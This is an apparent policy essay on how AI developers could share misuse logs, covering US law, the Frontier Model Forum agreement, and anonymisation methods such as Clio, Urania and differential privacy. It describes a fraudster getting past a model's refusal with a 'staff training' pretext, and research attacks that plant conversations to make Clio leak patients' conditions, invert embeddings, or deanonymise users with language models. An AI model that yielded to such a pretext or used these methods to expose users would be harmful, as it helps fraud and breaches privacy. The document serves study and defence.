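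AI developers would probably benefit most from sharing what only they can see, such as the order of an attacker's requests or the wording that got past a safeguard. They would gain much less from another list of phishing sites. They should also be careful with automated checks that accept only what other sources have already confirmed, since those checks would reject the newest methods.

### Members who take and don't give

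Members can also use an exchange without contributing to it. Vasan and colleagues cite a measurement in which 67% of security vendors analysed threats but only 17% shared intelligence. The US government's own exchange, Automated Indicator Sharing, has had the same problem. In 2018 the news site Nextgov reported that only six organisations outside the federal government were contributing. According to the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), the number of indicators in the programme fell by 93% between 2020 and 2022, partly because one federal agency stopped supplying them.

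Some companies contribute little because preparing a record takes so much work. Vasan and colleagues surveyed 18 practitioners at five organisations. Seventeen named the risk of exposing sensitive information as a recurring difficulty, and 13 named separating malicious traces from ordinary activity. The sample is too small to show how common these problems are, but it suggests that willingness to share won't be enough to produce many useful records.

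AI can do part of this work. The researchers tested Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the open-weight model GLM 5.2 on evidence from 49 malware samples and five replayed attacks. When told to put privacy first, the models found nearly every identifier the researchers had planted in the reports. But they sometimes confused the attacker's systems with the victim's and recovered only a fraction of the indicators, so an analyst still has to check each record before it leaves the company.

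None of these studies measured whether joining an ISAC reduces a company's losses. They give good reasons to share fresh information that others lack, but they don't show how many attacks such sharing prevents.

### What the 2015 Act protects

Banks that share information about an attack risk breaking antitrust law, which sometimes forbids competitors from exchanging information. A customer could also sue a bank over data it shared, and a journalist could request any data the bank gave the government. Congress passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 to reduce these risks.

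The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2025) summarises its main provisions:

- Companies may share information about cyberthreats with each other and with the federal government.
- They do not break antitrust law by doing so.
- They have protection from lawsuits over sharing that follows the Act's rules.
- Federal and state disclosure laws do not apply to the information.

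Regulators also cannot use the information against the company in regulatory proceedings, according to the think tank CNAS (2026).

In return, a company has to remove some personal information before sharing. The federal guidelines, quoted in Biometric Update's *Will Congress reaffirm US cyber threat sharing framework before its too late*, limit this duty to information "known at the time of sharing" to be personal and not directly related to a threat. The company may therefore leave in the attacker's email address, and it may also miss personal details that it does not recognise as such. The Congressional Research Service notes that recent inspector general reviews found no personal information shared in violation of the Act. That is reassuring about server addresses and file hashes, but less so about prompts, which contain far more personal detail.

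The Act may let AI developers share some material that other American law restricts. It allows companies to share threat indicators "notwithstanding any other provision of law", which appears to override the Stored Communications Act's ban on disclosing the contents of messages. If part of a prompt contained instructions for controlling malware, a developer could argue that this part was a threat indicator and send it to another company, or even a university, for a cybersecurity purpose. The argument would not cover the rest of the conversation.

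It would not cover much other misuse either. The Act defines a cybersecurity threat as something that could harm an information system or the data in it, so an ordinary propaganda campaign does not qualify. The definition also excludes conduct that only breaches a consumer terms-of-service agreement, so breaking a chatbot's usage policy is not enough by itself. The fake bank page would probably qualify because it steals codes that protect accounts, but the text message the man requested first might not.

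### Two lapses and another deadline

The Act had a ten-year limit, and Congress has renewed it only for short periods. The protections lapsed from 1 October to 12 November 2025 and again from 31 January to 3 February 2026, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026). The second renewal lasted until the end of September. A stopgap funding bill then moved the expiry date to 11 December 2026, according to DiMolfetta's *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (2026).

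Companies can still share information during a lapse, but the Act does not protect them when they do. It continues to protect sharing that took place before the lapse, as the law firm Mayer Brown (2025) explains.

Most of Congress seems to support the law. *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (Starks, 2026) reports that the House version of the annual defence bill would extend it for ten years, but the Senate version would not. The main obstacle is Rand Paul, the Republican who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee. He wants any long renewal to bar federal officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech.

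The lapses unintentionally tested how much the protections matter. The security chief of Health-ISAC, the health industry's exchange, said the first lapse had almost no effect on the rate of sharing, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA 2015 Receives Extension, Offering Brief Relief for Cyber Information Sharing*. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, an exchange for security companies, said in Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) that he hadn't seen "too much change" either. But he thought the uncertainty might have discouraged new organisations from starting to share.

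If Daniel is right, AI developers have more to lose from the uncertainty than banks do. Banks already have contracts, habits and trusted colleagues that can carry them through a six-week gap, while AI developers are still deciding what they can safely tell each other.

### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

The AI industry's main exchange belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, an association that large developers founded in 2023. In March 2025, the Forum announced in *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* that all its members had signed a voluntary agreement to share information about risks to national security and public safety. The participants are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

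The agreement lets members share information about three things. The first is vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks and other ways around a model's safeguards. The second is threats, which the Forum defines as attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or manipulate it. The third is capabilities of concern, meaning abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to develop biological weapons or conducting cyberattacks.

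These categories fit some of the misuse in developers' logs much better than the rest. The table applies the published definitions to several cases, though the members' contract may be more specific.

| What a developer finds in its logs | Does it fit the agreement? |
|---|---|
| A new jailbreak | Yes, as a vulnerability |
| A hacker who tricks a model into attacking a company's network | Probably, as manipulation or a cyberattack capability |
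| A user who gets dangerous help with a pathogen | Probably, as a capability of concern |
| A fraudster who uses a jailbreak to make a fake bank page | The jailbreak does, but the fraud may not |
| A fraudster who asks openly for an ordinary bank message | Probably not |
| Propagandists who polish reports to their superiors | Probably not |

The last two users ask the model for ordinary writing and use it to deceive other people, without attacking the model itself. A developer that bans them has no clear reason under the agreement to warn the other five developers, even if those users open accounts there the next day. The developer could still warn them in other ways. When the Forum announced the agreement, it said it had already helped alert researchers at other member companies to OpenAI's public threat reports.

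Recipients may use the shared information only to make AI safer and more secure. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses, including profiling attackers, testing models, improving monitoring systems and preparing for incidents. Members may also use the information to generate synthetic data and train their models on that data to fix known safety gaps. These limits resemble purpose limitation in privacy law, though they mostly protect companies from their competitors. The Forum's description does not mention how long recipients may keep the information or what happens if it concerns an innocent user.

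#### The first year

The Forum's February 2026 progress update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, reports that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for "dual-use" prompts, which could serve either legitimate science and security work or an attack. In May it said the exchange had led to concrete improvements at member companies.

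The exchange may have worked well, but neither document gives the number of items shared or the number of members that contributed, and neither describes a single case.

The Forum plans to open the exchange to more participants, starting with other developers of advanced models. It is also considering ways to share with governments. "Safety research" is one of the nine permitted uses, but academics can get the material only if a member finds another way to give it to them.

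#### Sharing to stop Chinese copies

The best-known use of the exchange is to protect members' own products from distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. Companies often distill their own models, but American developers accuse Chinese competitors of distilling American models without permission. In February 2026 Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to exchange messages with Claude more than 16 million times.

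That is an average of fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which could look like heavy ordinary use. The pattern becomes clear only when an analyst connects the accounts. Another developer could recognise it sooner if it knew the wording of the prompts or how the accounts were paid for. In April 2026 Bloomberg reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun to share information about such copying through the Forum.

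This sharing shows that rivals can cooperate on misuse when it costs all of them money. It is weaker evidence that they would cooperate on fraud, where banks and their customers bear the losses. It also raises a more serious antitrust question than sharing a list of malicious servers, because the companies are cooperating against competitors. Bloomberg reported that uncertainty about antitrust rules had limited what they shared. Daniel told Roll Call that existing definitions could arguably cover much of what AI companies need, but that Congress should update the 2015 Act to include distillation attacks.

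### Why antitrust law matters more for AI developers

American antitrust agencies said in 2014 that properly designed exchanges of cyberthreat information were unlikely to break the law. They reasoned that such information is usually technical and differs from prices or business plans.

That reasoning works well for a file hash but less well for a capability of concern, because a developer that warns its rivals about what its unreleased model can do also tells them about its next product. Even sharing a jailbreak can reveal how a company's safeguards work.

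*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a report on secret tampering with AI models, warns that existing antitrust protections may not cover data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful examples in a developer's training data. The report urges DHS to create an explicit safe harbour for sharing information about such attacks. Amending the 2015 Act would give firmer protection, because a department's assurance might not stop a private company from suing.

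Export controls can have a similar effect. Hersman (2026), in *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, points out that a laboratory could face criminal liability for sharing findings that might help someone build a weapon. Its lawyers might therefore advise it to tell nobody, not even the people best able to judge the danger.

### An AI centre for critical infrastructure, or for developers?

The White House proposed an AI-ISAC in its AI Action Plan of July 2025. DHS would lead it and share information about AI security threats with critical infrastructure such as power grids and hospitals. Banerjee and Aarne object that this design serves companies that use AI but leaves out those that develop it.

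The proposed exchange for AI developers would include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, along with the main data centre operators and agencies such as the FBI and the National Security Agency. The agencies would tell developers which foreign groups were targeting them, and developers would report new methods of attack. The proposal focuses on protecting models from theft and tampering, so it might not cover a customer who uses an unaltered model for fraud.

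*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) proposes a broader scope that explicitly includes the misuse of deployed systems. The team interviewed more than 20 leaders and experts, who ranked information sharing second in importance and sixth in cost-effectiveness among ways to improve AI security. Gekker and colleagues accept that the Forum already coordinates some companies, but find gaps in its membership, depth on security and day-to-day sharing.

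They also suggest ways to deal with members who benefit without contributing. An exchange could charge fees, set expectations for contributions, or make access depend on reporting incidents. With the last option, companies may send trivial records just to keep their access. Rewarding new and useful records would work better, though someone would have to judge which records qualify.

#### A classified centre

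Hersman, a former director of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, proposes an AI Threat Fusion Center that could handle classified information. A developer may notice someone asking how to make a pathogen spread more easily, while an intelligence agency knows that a hostile state has started a project to do this. Each needs the other's evidence to interpret its own well. The centre would start with biological risks and bring together company staff and officials who hold security clearances.

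Companies would provide "high-risk prompts and outputs" and patterns of suspicious behaviour, but not identifiable user logs or proprietary information. The centre would have no role in law enforcement or in gathering foreign intelligence, and regulators could not use its data to punish companies. Hersman also wants strong protections for civil liberties.

These limits would reduce the risk to users, but prompts can identify people even without account names. The limits would also make some investigations harder. If two developers sent similar prompts without account details, the centre might not be able to tell one determined person from two curious students. It would need a way to ask the developers whether the accounts matched, and rules about when it could ask.

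Classification would also keep out most independent researchers. That may be acceptable for biological weapons, where publication could help an attacker, but it would be a poor model for phishing or propaganda.

#### What governments have done

The American government has supported the idea of an exchange more than any particular design. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave agencies 120 days to build partnerships with AI companies, partly to share threat intelligence. According to Hersman, the memorandum focused on cybersecurity and did not call for a permanent centre like the one she proposes.

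In November the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, listed long-term liability protection for information sharing among 16 policy options. Experts had told the GAO that companies hesitate to share information about AI tools because they are unsure about liability, Bureaucracy Times reported. The GAO published its report three weeks before the 2015 Act was due to expire.

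### Reporting duties and secrecy

The Forum has also warned governments against mixing voluntary sharing with mandatory reporting. In its May 2026 brief, it argues that if taking part in an exchange can trigger a duty to report to a regulator, companies "will rationally limit what they share". A developer that shares an uncertain warning sign with its rivals does not want to have to explain it to a government as well.

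The concern is reasonable, especially for near misses and early suspicions, which are often wrong. But it doesn't justify letting a company withhold a serious incident from a regulator just because it has already discussed the incident with competitors. A law could base the duty to report on what happened, so that sharing would neither create nor remove that duty. The Forum may also overstate the danger, since members of established exchanges kept sharing through a six-week lapse in the 2015 Act's legal protection.

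The Forum's secrecy is harder to defend. It has good reasons to hide working jailbreaks and the names of suspects, but those reasons don't apply to summary statistics. Lantern, the child-safety exchange, publishes how many signals its members share and how many accounts they act on, although some of those figures are unflattering. The Forum could publish the number of records in each category, how many members contributed, how long they took to share a discovery, and how often a record turned out to be wrong.

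An independent auditor could test whether an exchange helps without publishing anything dangerous. Suppose 80 of one member's 100 jailbreaks worked on another member's model before they were shared, and 20 worked a month later. The exchange might have helped, but developers improve their safeguards anyway, so the auditor would also need to test similar jailbreaks that nobody had shared. If the success rate for those fell from 80% to 60% over the same month, sharing could plausibly account for the other 40 percentage points of the drop.

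## Can logs be anonymised and still be useful?

Developers can remove most of the personal detail from a misuse log, but doing so usually removes much of its research value. The methods that best protect privacy hide anything only a few people did, which often includes the worst misuse.

Suppose the man with the fake bank page has a longer conversation. He asks a chatbot for a text message that appears to come from Helen Marsh, who manages the only bank branch in the town of Calder Bay, and he pastes in 40 customers' phone numbers. He then asks for a page that collects one-time codes, and the model refuses. When he says the page is for a staff training exercise, the model writes it. He mentions that a hosting company took down his last page on Tuesday and that he needs the new one before his night shift at the ferry terminal. A classifier flags the conversation, and a reviewer confirms the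 fraud.

A threat researcher would want to know how the user got past the refusal, how he chose his targets and whether other people used the same excuse. The developer also has to plan for an attacker who obtains the shared data and tries to identify the people in it.

### Removing names

The simplest method is to use software that replaces names, phone numbers and addresses with placeholders. The researcher loses little, because the log still contains the excuse, the order of the requests and the takedown. But an attacker who knew the area might recognise the ferry worker, and if the software missed the name of the town, anyone could find Marsh on the bank's website.

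Such software misses some names. *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?* (2025) reports that language models found 20–40% fewer names when the names were ambiguous, such as those that are also place names.

WildChat, a published collection of a million conversations with the Allen Institute's free chatbot, shows that logs can still contain a lot of personal information after cleaning. According to *WildFeedback* (2024), WildChat's creators used Microsoft's Presidio and name-recognition software to remove personal details. *Trust No Bot* (2024) still found deeply personal disclosures in the collection, even though users did not need an account. Personal details appeared in 48% of translation requests and 16% of code-editing requests in the sample, probably because people paste in whole letters or files without thinking about what they contain. Detection software is also poor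 at catching a sexual preference or drug habit that someone describes without naming anyone.

The other large public collection, LMSYS-Chat-1M, contains a million conversations from a website where people could try 25 different models. Its creators also tried to remove personal information. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) analysed both collections in *Clio* and found that LMSYS users were especially likely to test what models would do. One large group of conversations requested extreme sexual, hateful and abusive content. These collections contain some misuse, but much of it comes from people testing a model's limits, who may behave differently from someone robbing bank customers.

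### Account codes and the AOL searches

The developer could also replace the man's account name with a code, such as User 5182, and use the same code for all his conversations. The researcher could then see him return every ten days, change his excuses and move from one bank to another. But linking the conversations would also help an attacker identify him, because each one adds another clue.

In August 2006 the internet company AOL published about 20 million searches by roughly 650,000 people, with a number in place of each user's name. Within days, Michael Barbaro and Tom Zeller of *The New York Times* had identified user 4417749 as Thelma Arnold, a 62-year-old widow in Lilburn, Georgia. She had searched for landscapers in Lilburn and for several people named Arnold, and her searches identified her only when combined. AOL withdrew the files, but people had already copied them.

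WildChat carries a smaller version of this risk. It has no account codes, but it includes hashed internet addresses and browser details, which *WildFeedback* points out could let researchers connect conversations from the same person.

The reporters had to follow up Arnold's searches themselves, but language models can now do much of that work. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) had models extract identifying features from a person's text, search for similar profiles and then compare the best candidates in detail. When set so that 90% of its matches were right, the method identified up to 68% of the people in the search, while the best older method identified almost none. With internet access, their AI agent also identified users of the technology forum Hacker News and people whom Anthropic had interviewed about their work. Tianshi Li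 of Northeastern University had separately linked six of 24 interviews with scientists in the same Anthropic collection to particular publications.

These experiments involved people who had left traces online. A careful fraudster may have no public profile to match, while a novelist flagged by mistake has probably given interviews about her book. Codes may therefore protect guilty users better than innocent ones. The developer could reduce the risk by giving every conversation a new code, but the researcher could not then recognise a slow campaign spread across several conversations.

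### Sharing embeddings

A developer could keep the text private and share only an embedding, a list of numbers that a model computes from it. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists, so an embedding can match two requests that share hardly any words, which an ordinary hash cannot do. A second developer could use the embedding to find its own users who had tried the training excuse. A researcher could measure whether such requests were becoming more common, but could not read them.

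An attacker can often turn the numbers back into text, even though they look meaningless. In 2023 John Morris and colleagues built a program that guesses the text, compares the guess's embedding with the target, and repeatedly corrects the guess. According to *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (2026), the program recovered 92% of 32-token texts exactly in its best reported setting. A token is a word or part of one, so 32 tokens is roughly the length of the fake message from the bank.

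That program needed five million training examples for each embedding model. *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (2025) describes a method that works on any embedding model without separate training. In tests on emails from the energy company Enron, it recovered sensitive information at a rate above 80% for every model tested.

Long conversations should be harder to recover from their embeddings, because an embedding of the same length has to represent many more words. Adding random noise to the embeddings weakens the 2023 method, but it also makes legitimate matching less accurate. A developer should therefore guard the embedding of a short prompt almost as carefully as the prompt itself.

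### How Clio summarises groups of conversations

Developers can also describe groups of conversations without releasing anything about a single one. Anthropic's Clio, now called Anthropic Insights, does this in several steps, as Tamkin and colleagues explain:

1. A small Claude model reads each conversation and answers a question about it, such as what the user wanted, while leaving out names and other identifying details.
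2. Clio computes an embedding of each answer and puts similar ones into groups.
3. It discards groups with too few conversations or too few accounts.
4. A larger Claude model reads a sample of answers from each remaining group, along with similar answers from outside it, and writes a title and a two-sentence description.
5. Claude scores each description for privacy from 1 to 5, and Clio removes those that score below 3.
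6. Clio arranges the groups into a hierarchy that analysts can browse.

The man's conversation might end up in a group called "Create bank impersonation messages and login pages". A researcher would see how many conversations were in the group, but would probably not learn about the refusal, the training excuse or the takedown.

*Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (Handa, Tamkin and colleagues, 2025), a study of how people use Claude at work, counted a task only if it appeared in at least 15 conversations from at least five accounts. That rule would exclude a type of fraud that appeared in 500 conversations if they all came from one account.

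Clio's developers tested its privacy on 5,000 conversations. An automated auditor found private information in about 10% of the original conversations, 1.5% of the individual summaries and none of the final group descriptions. The auditor had correctly classified 98% of a separate set of 1,237 test examples. These are good results, but the last one is based on far fewer than 5,000 cases, because each group description covers many conversations. If there were 100 groups, finding no failures would still be compatible with a true failure rate as high as about 3%.

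In a small experiment for *CanaryBench*, Mehta (2026) planted fake identifiers in invented conversations and had a program summarise each group of conversations by quoting from it. Of the 52 groups with planted identifiers, 50 leaked at least one. Requiring at least 25 conversations per group and deleting recognisable identifiers stopped every leak, but also reduced the number of published groups from 54 to 32.

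#### What outsiders could see

In 2026 Anthropic let teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR design their own studies of roughly 250,000 conversations each. The teams received Clio's group descriptions and counts, but no conversations. Anthropic shared most of the descriptions of misuse, but withheld or edited those that described how users had got around its safeguards. A threat researcher would therefore probably not have learned about the training excuse, even if it had been common enough to form a group.

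Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) reports that privacy specialists at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify people in the results and failed, though they did link one group to a popular open-source project. In response, Anthropic plans to raise its minimum group sizes substantially, which will protect users further but hide more of the rare behaviour.

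Anthropic also warns researchers not to use the descriptions to measure how common a harm is. Claude's descriptions tend to make ambiguous behaviour sound alarming, and two runs on the same conversations produce different groups. Researchers can get better estimates by having a model sort conversations into fixed categories, including "nothing notable".

When Anthropic uses Clio to look for abuse, it turns off the minimum group sizes and the final privacy check, and a few authorised employees can trace results to accounts. Tamkin and colleagues report that this exposed a network of automated accounts producing spam for search engines, although no single conversation broke the rules. Clio also showed that the company's classifiers had wrongly flagged people asking for help with their CVs and players discussing the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters. But Tamkin and colleagues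 say Clio is not useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse.

### An attack on a copy of Clio

Clio's protections depend on language models following instructions, and an outsider may be able to interfere with that. For *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) built a local copy of Clio and added invented medical conversations to real ones from WildChat. They then planted conversations written to make the group descriptions reveal a particular patient's medical condition.

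In a test with Claude models and 1,000 background conversations, an attacker who knew a patient's age, gender and one symptom identified the disease in 39% of cases. A language model guessing from the same facts, without Clio's output, was right in 22%. With 100,000 background conversations, a more cautious version of the attack succeeded for only 2% of patients, even though the attacker knew five symptoms. But this version made no wrong guesses, so the attacker could be confident in each result. Clio's automated privacy check also missed serious leaks.

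Anthropic considers such an attack possible but impractical, because it publishes the dates of a study's sample only afterwards and the planted conversations would have to survive random sampling and human review. Annamalai and colleagues reply that malicious users already send millions of conversations to Claude, and that outside researchers or their acquaintances might know a study's design in advance. Kairouz helped develop Urania, a Google system that competes with Clio, though this does not affect the measurements.

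Anthropic has the better argument for studies of ordinary use. If a study sampled one conversation in a thousand, an attacker looking for one patient's conversation would have a 99.9% chance of missing it. That protection would disappear if a developer summarised its entire misuse log, because every flagged conversation would be included. An attacker could also get planted conversations into the log by making them look abusive.

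### Differential privacy

Differential privacy, which Facebook used for its Social Science One data, provides a mathematical limit on what published results can reveal about one person, whatever the attacker already knows. Imagine two datasets, D and D′, that are identical except that only one includes the man's record. A method M of publishing results is differentially private if, for every set S of possible results,

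Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The inequality must also hold with D and D′ swapped. A smaller epsilon (ε) gives stronger protection, and delta (δ) is a tiny allowance for failure. If δ is zero and ε is 1, no result can be more than about 2.7 times as likely with the man's record as without it. An attacker who thought there was a 50% chance that the man was in the data could become at most 73% sure, or 52.5% sure if ε were 0.1.

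Suppose a developer wants to publish how many users attempted bank fraud. Each user counts once, so adding or removing one person changes the total by at most 1. The developer can meet the definition, with δ = 0, by adding noise from a Laplace distribution, a symmetrical curve with a sharp peak at zero. The noise has a standard deviation of √2/ε, which is about 1.4 when ε is 1 and 14 when ε is 0.1. The table shows where the published figure would fall 95% of the time.

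| True number of users | At ε = 1 | At ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 397 to 403 | 370 to 430 |
| 3 | 0 to 6 | −27 to 33 |

The count of 400 is useful at both settings. The count of 3, which could be people seeking help with a dangerous pathogen, is doubtful at the first setting and meaningless at the second, where the published figure would be negative more than a third of the time.

A cleverer method could not avoid losing rare, severe misuse, because the loss follows from the privacy protection itself. Removing three such users means removing one person three times, so any result can be at most e^(3ε) times as likely with all three as with none. At an epsilon of 0.1 that is only 1.35 times, which is too little to tell the two situations apart. A method that reliably revealed three people would give too little protection to each of them.

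Repeated publication makes the problem worse because the epsilons add up. Ten counts of the same users, each with an epsilon of 0.1, have a combined epsilon of 1.

### Urania and its cost

Google's Urania summarises conversations with differential privacy (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025). It groups embeddings of the conversations with a private algorithm, adds noise to the size of each group and drops those that then seem too small. A language model chooses up to five keywords for each sampled conversation from a fixed list, and Urania adds noise to the keyword counts. A model then writes a description from the most common keywords without seeing any conversation.

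For the man's group, the final model might receive the keywords "bank", "message", "login" and "security". It could not pass on Helen Marsh's name, which would not be among them. Planted conversations could still distort a description, but they could not remove the mathematical limit on what it reveals about the man's conversation.

Liu and colleagues tested Urania on conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M. At the loosest privacy setting, it covered 72% of the topics that a simplified version of Clio found, but at the strictest it covered only 8%, and the number of groups fell from about 3,700 to 300. Even the strictest setting had a total epsilon of about 5, which allows a result to be up to 148 times as likely when a given conversation is included as when it is left out. Language models asked to compare individual summaries preferred Urania's in 62–70% of cases, so the summaries it produces can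 be good even when most topics are missing.

The guarantee also covers each conversation separately, not everything a user has typed. If epsilon is 1 per conversation, the limit for a user with ten conversations is e^10, or about 22,000, which is hardly any protection.

A very large dataset can still be useful under stricter privacy settings. In *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses*, Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) applied Urania to 2.1 million conversations in which people created or edited images with Google's Gemini. They kept the total epsilon at or below 0.04 and still described about 800 groups, after excluding any with fewer than 50 conversations. That was enough to study product photographs and social media trends. But at that epsilon, Laplace noise on a single count would have a standard deviation of about 35, enough to hide a group of a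 dozen serious offenders.

### Synthetic copies

A developer can also publish artificial data that resemble the real log. *SHIP* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that sorts conversations into categories and then generates an artificial table with similar statistical patterns, under differential privacy. If the categories recorded the type of fraud and whether the model first refused, a researcher could estimate how often bank fraudsters persisted after a refusal. Clio's groups do not directly show how such features combine.

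Rare categories are still a problem because the system can discover a category from the data only if its noisy count exceeds 1 + σz, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and z depends on δ. If σ were 10 and δ one in a million, z would be about 4.75 and the threshold about 49. Chen and colleagues reduce the problem by using a language model to suggest categories that the data may have missed. This could restore "pathogen research" to the table, but a count of 3 would still be unreliable. The system also had difficulty with questions about long sequences of changing topics, and threat researchers often want to study the order of an offender's requests.

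Alternatively, a language model could write a new conversation in which an invented fraudster at an invented bank uses the same training excuse. Developers could use this conversation to test whether their classifiers recognise the excuse, but it would not show whether, or how often, anyone had tried the excuse. The model might also copy unusual details, such as the night shift at the ferry terminal, so a synthetic conversation is not automatically private.

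### Secure research environments

The developer could instead leave most of the text intact and control who reads it. In a secure research environment, approved researchers work on a system run by the data's owner or a trusted third party. They cannot download the records, the system logs what they open, and staff check their results before release. Many of these environments use the "Five Safes", a checklist developed by Britain's statistical office in the early 2000s that covers the project, the people, the setting, the data and the results.

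A researcher there could read the man's whole conversation, notice the training excuse and look for it in other accounts. She could also judge whether the reviewer was right to flag him. An outside attacker would see only what she published, unless someone broke into the system. But she might recognise Marsh or remember the ferry terminal, so the arrangement depends partly on her honesty.

Numbers are easier to check for identifying details than text. Staff can require every figure in a table to cover at least ten people, but no such rule works for a quotation. A distinctive sentence could identify the person who wrote it if they had also used it in public, so a researcher might have to paraphrase it.

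Health researchers in England often work under a stricter arrangement. With OpenSAFELY, which a team led from Oxford launched in 2020, they write their analysis using dummy data, and the system runs it on real patients' records without showing them the records. Anthropic's pilot was similar and used WildChat as the practice data. Some questions that worked on WildChat produced misleading categories when applied to Claude users, who behave differently, and Anthropic removed one of the Oxford team's questions because it suspected the wording was bad. Anthropic acknowledged that such errors are hard to catch when nobody can read the conversations. A threat researcher would face the same problem whenever a model had to decide whether a request was malicious.

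### Which questions each form can answer

| Form of data | Questions it suits | Questions it suits poorly | What an attacker might recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text without names | How offenders word requests and get past refusals | Whether the same person returned | People recognisable from their job, town or story |
| Text with account codes | How one offender's methods change over months | What the offender did elsewhere | More, because clues accumulate |
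| Embeddings | Whether two companies receive similar requests | What users intended | Short texts, sometimes word for word |
| Group summaries | Which common kinds of misuse exist, and what classifiers wrongly flag | Rare cases, exact rates, sequences of requests | Occasional details, if planted conversations work |
| Differentially private counts | How common frequent misuse is, and whether it is growing | Anything involving a handful of people | Very little about one person, if epsilon is small and covers all their conversations |
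| Synthetic conversations | Whether a classifier recognises a known method | Whether something happened, or how often | Details the model copied |
| Supervised access to text | Rare and severe cases, wrongful flags, slow campaigns | Questions that need other companies' records | Little from outside, but a dishonest researcher could learn a great deal |

An outsider would need supervised access to the logs to check Anthropic's estimate that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work in the 2025 espionage campaign. One group of operators ran that campaign, so summaries and counts designed to hide small groups would leave out the evidence needed for the check.

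## What risks do researchers take, and what risks does the material carry?

Supervised access to full conversations is the best way to study rare and severe misuse, but reading them may harm researchers' mental health, and opening some attachments can be a crime. Researchers who publish on online abuse have also faced lawsuits and threats. If the conversations leak, they can help future offenders.

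### What the work does to people

Most of the evidence comes from content moderators, who review material that users or software have flagged. *I've Seen Enough* (Gauthier, Ali and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 166 of them, recruited through contractors in India, Colombia, Mexico and the Philippines. These moderators spent an average of three hours a day on distressing material, and two-thirds had reviewed content involving the physical or sexual abuse of children. The study also compared 19 moderators in the Seattle area with 26 data labellers and technical support workers there, who did not expect to see distressing material. Clinical interviewers assessed both Seattle groups.

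| Group | Probable PTSD, by questionnaire | PTSD, by interview | Probable depression, by questionnaire |
|---|---|---|---|
| 166 international moderators | 26% | No interviews | 48% |
| 19 Seattle moderators | 26% | 5% (one person) | 42% |
| 26 Seattle support workers | 15% | None | 31% |

The questionnaires suggest that about one moderator in four has post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), but the interviewers diagnosed it in only one of 19. Some of the symptoms on the questionnaires probably had other causes, since 15% of the support workers also scored above the cut-off. However, one case in 19 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from almost zero to 26%, so the interviews don't rule out the questionnaires' figure.

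The interviews gave a clearer result for mood disorders, such as depression. Moderators were about eight times as likely as support workers to have one at the time, but the groups were so small that this could mean six people compared with one.

The benefit of shorter hours is uncertain. Earlier surveys by Ruth Spence and colleagues found more distress among moderators who saw more traumatic material, but Gauthier and colleagues found no clear link between daily hours of exposure and symptoms in their international sample. Moderators who cope badly may leave or move to easier work, which would hide a real effect.

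Studies of other professions also find harm. In 2014 Michael Bourke and Sarah Craun surveyed 600 members of American task forces that investigate child exploitation online, and about a quarter had high or severe symptoms of secondary traumatic stress. That year Anthony Feinstein and colleagues reported on 116 journalists who handled violent footage sent in by the public. Those who viewed it more frequently had more symptoms, and the length of each session mattered less. There is much less evidence about academic researchers.

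### How far the results apply to text

A misuse log consists mostly of text, while content moderators see pictures, video and text. Moderators often decide within 10 to 30 seconds, sometimes thousands of times in a shift, according to *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*. A threat researcher might spend an hour on one conversation and follow the same offender for months. She would see fewer cases but know much more about each, perhaps including a child's name.

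Text alone can cause distress. In January 2023 Billy Perrigo of *TIME* reported that workers in Kenya had labelled written descriptions of violence and sexual abuse to help OpenAI train a filter. All four workers he interviewed said the job had scarred them. Four interviews can't show how common such harm is, but they are a good reason not to assume that text is safe. Gauthier and colleagues found more severe PTSD symptoms among moderators who tended to think in pictures, which suggests that written descriptions may also harm some readers.

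Red-teamers, who test AI models by trying to make them misbehave, also work largely with text. But *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025) points out that they role-play with the model and help create the abuse. Someone reading a log does not have to play the offender, so studies of red-teamers may overstate that part of the risk to log readers.

### Protections for the people who read

Some protections work only for images. In 2019 Sowmya Karunakaran and Rashmi Ramakrishnan tested two of them with Google's reviewers. Turning images grey reduced their emotional impact, but reviewers found fully blurred images hard to work with. Psychologists including Lewitzka, Liebeknecht and colleagues are still studying the method, as in *Evaluating image modification as a harm reduction approach in content moderation* (2026).

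The nearest equivalent for text is to have a model summarise a conversation so the researcher can decide whether to open it. This would spare her some reading, but the summaries can be exaggerated, so she would still have to check the original in doubtful cases.

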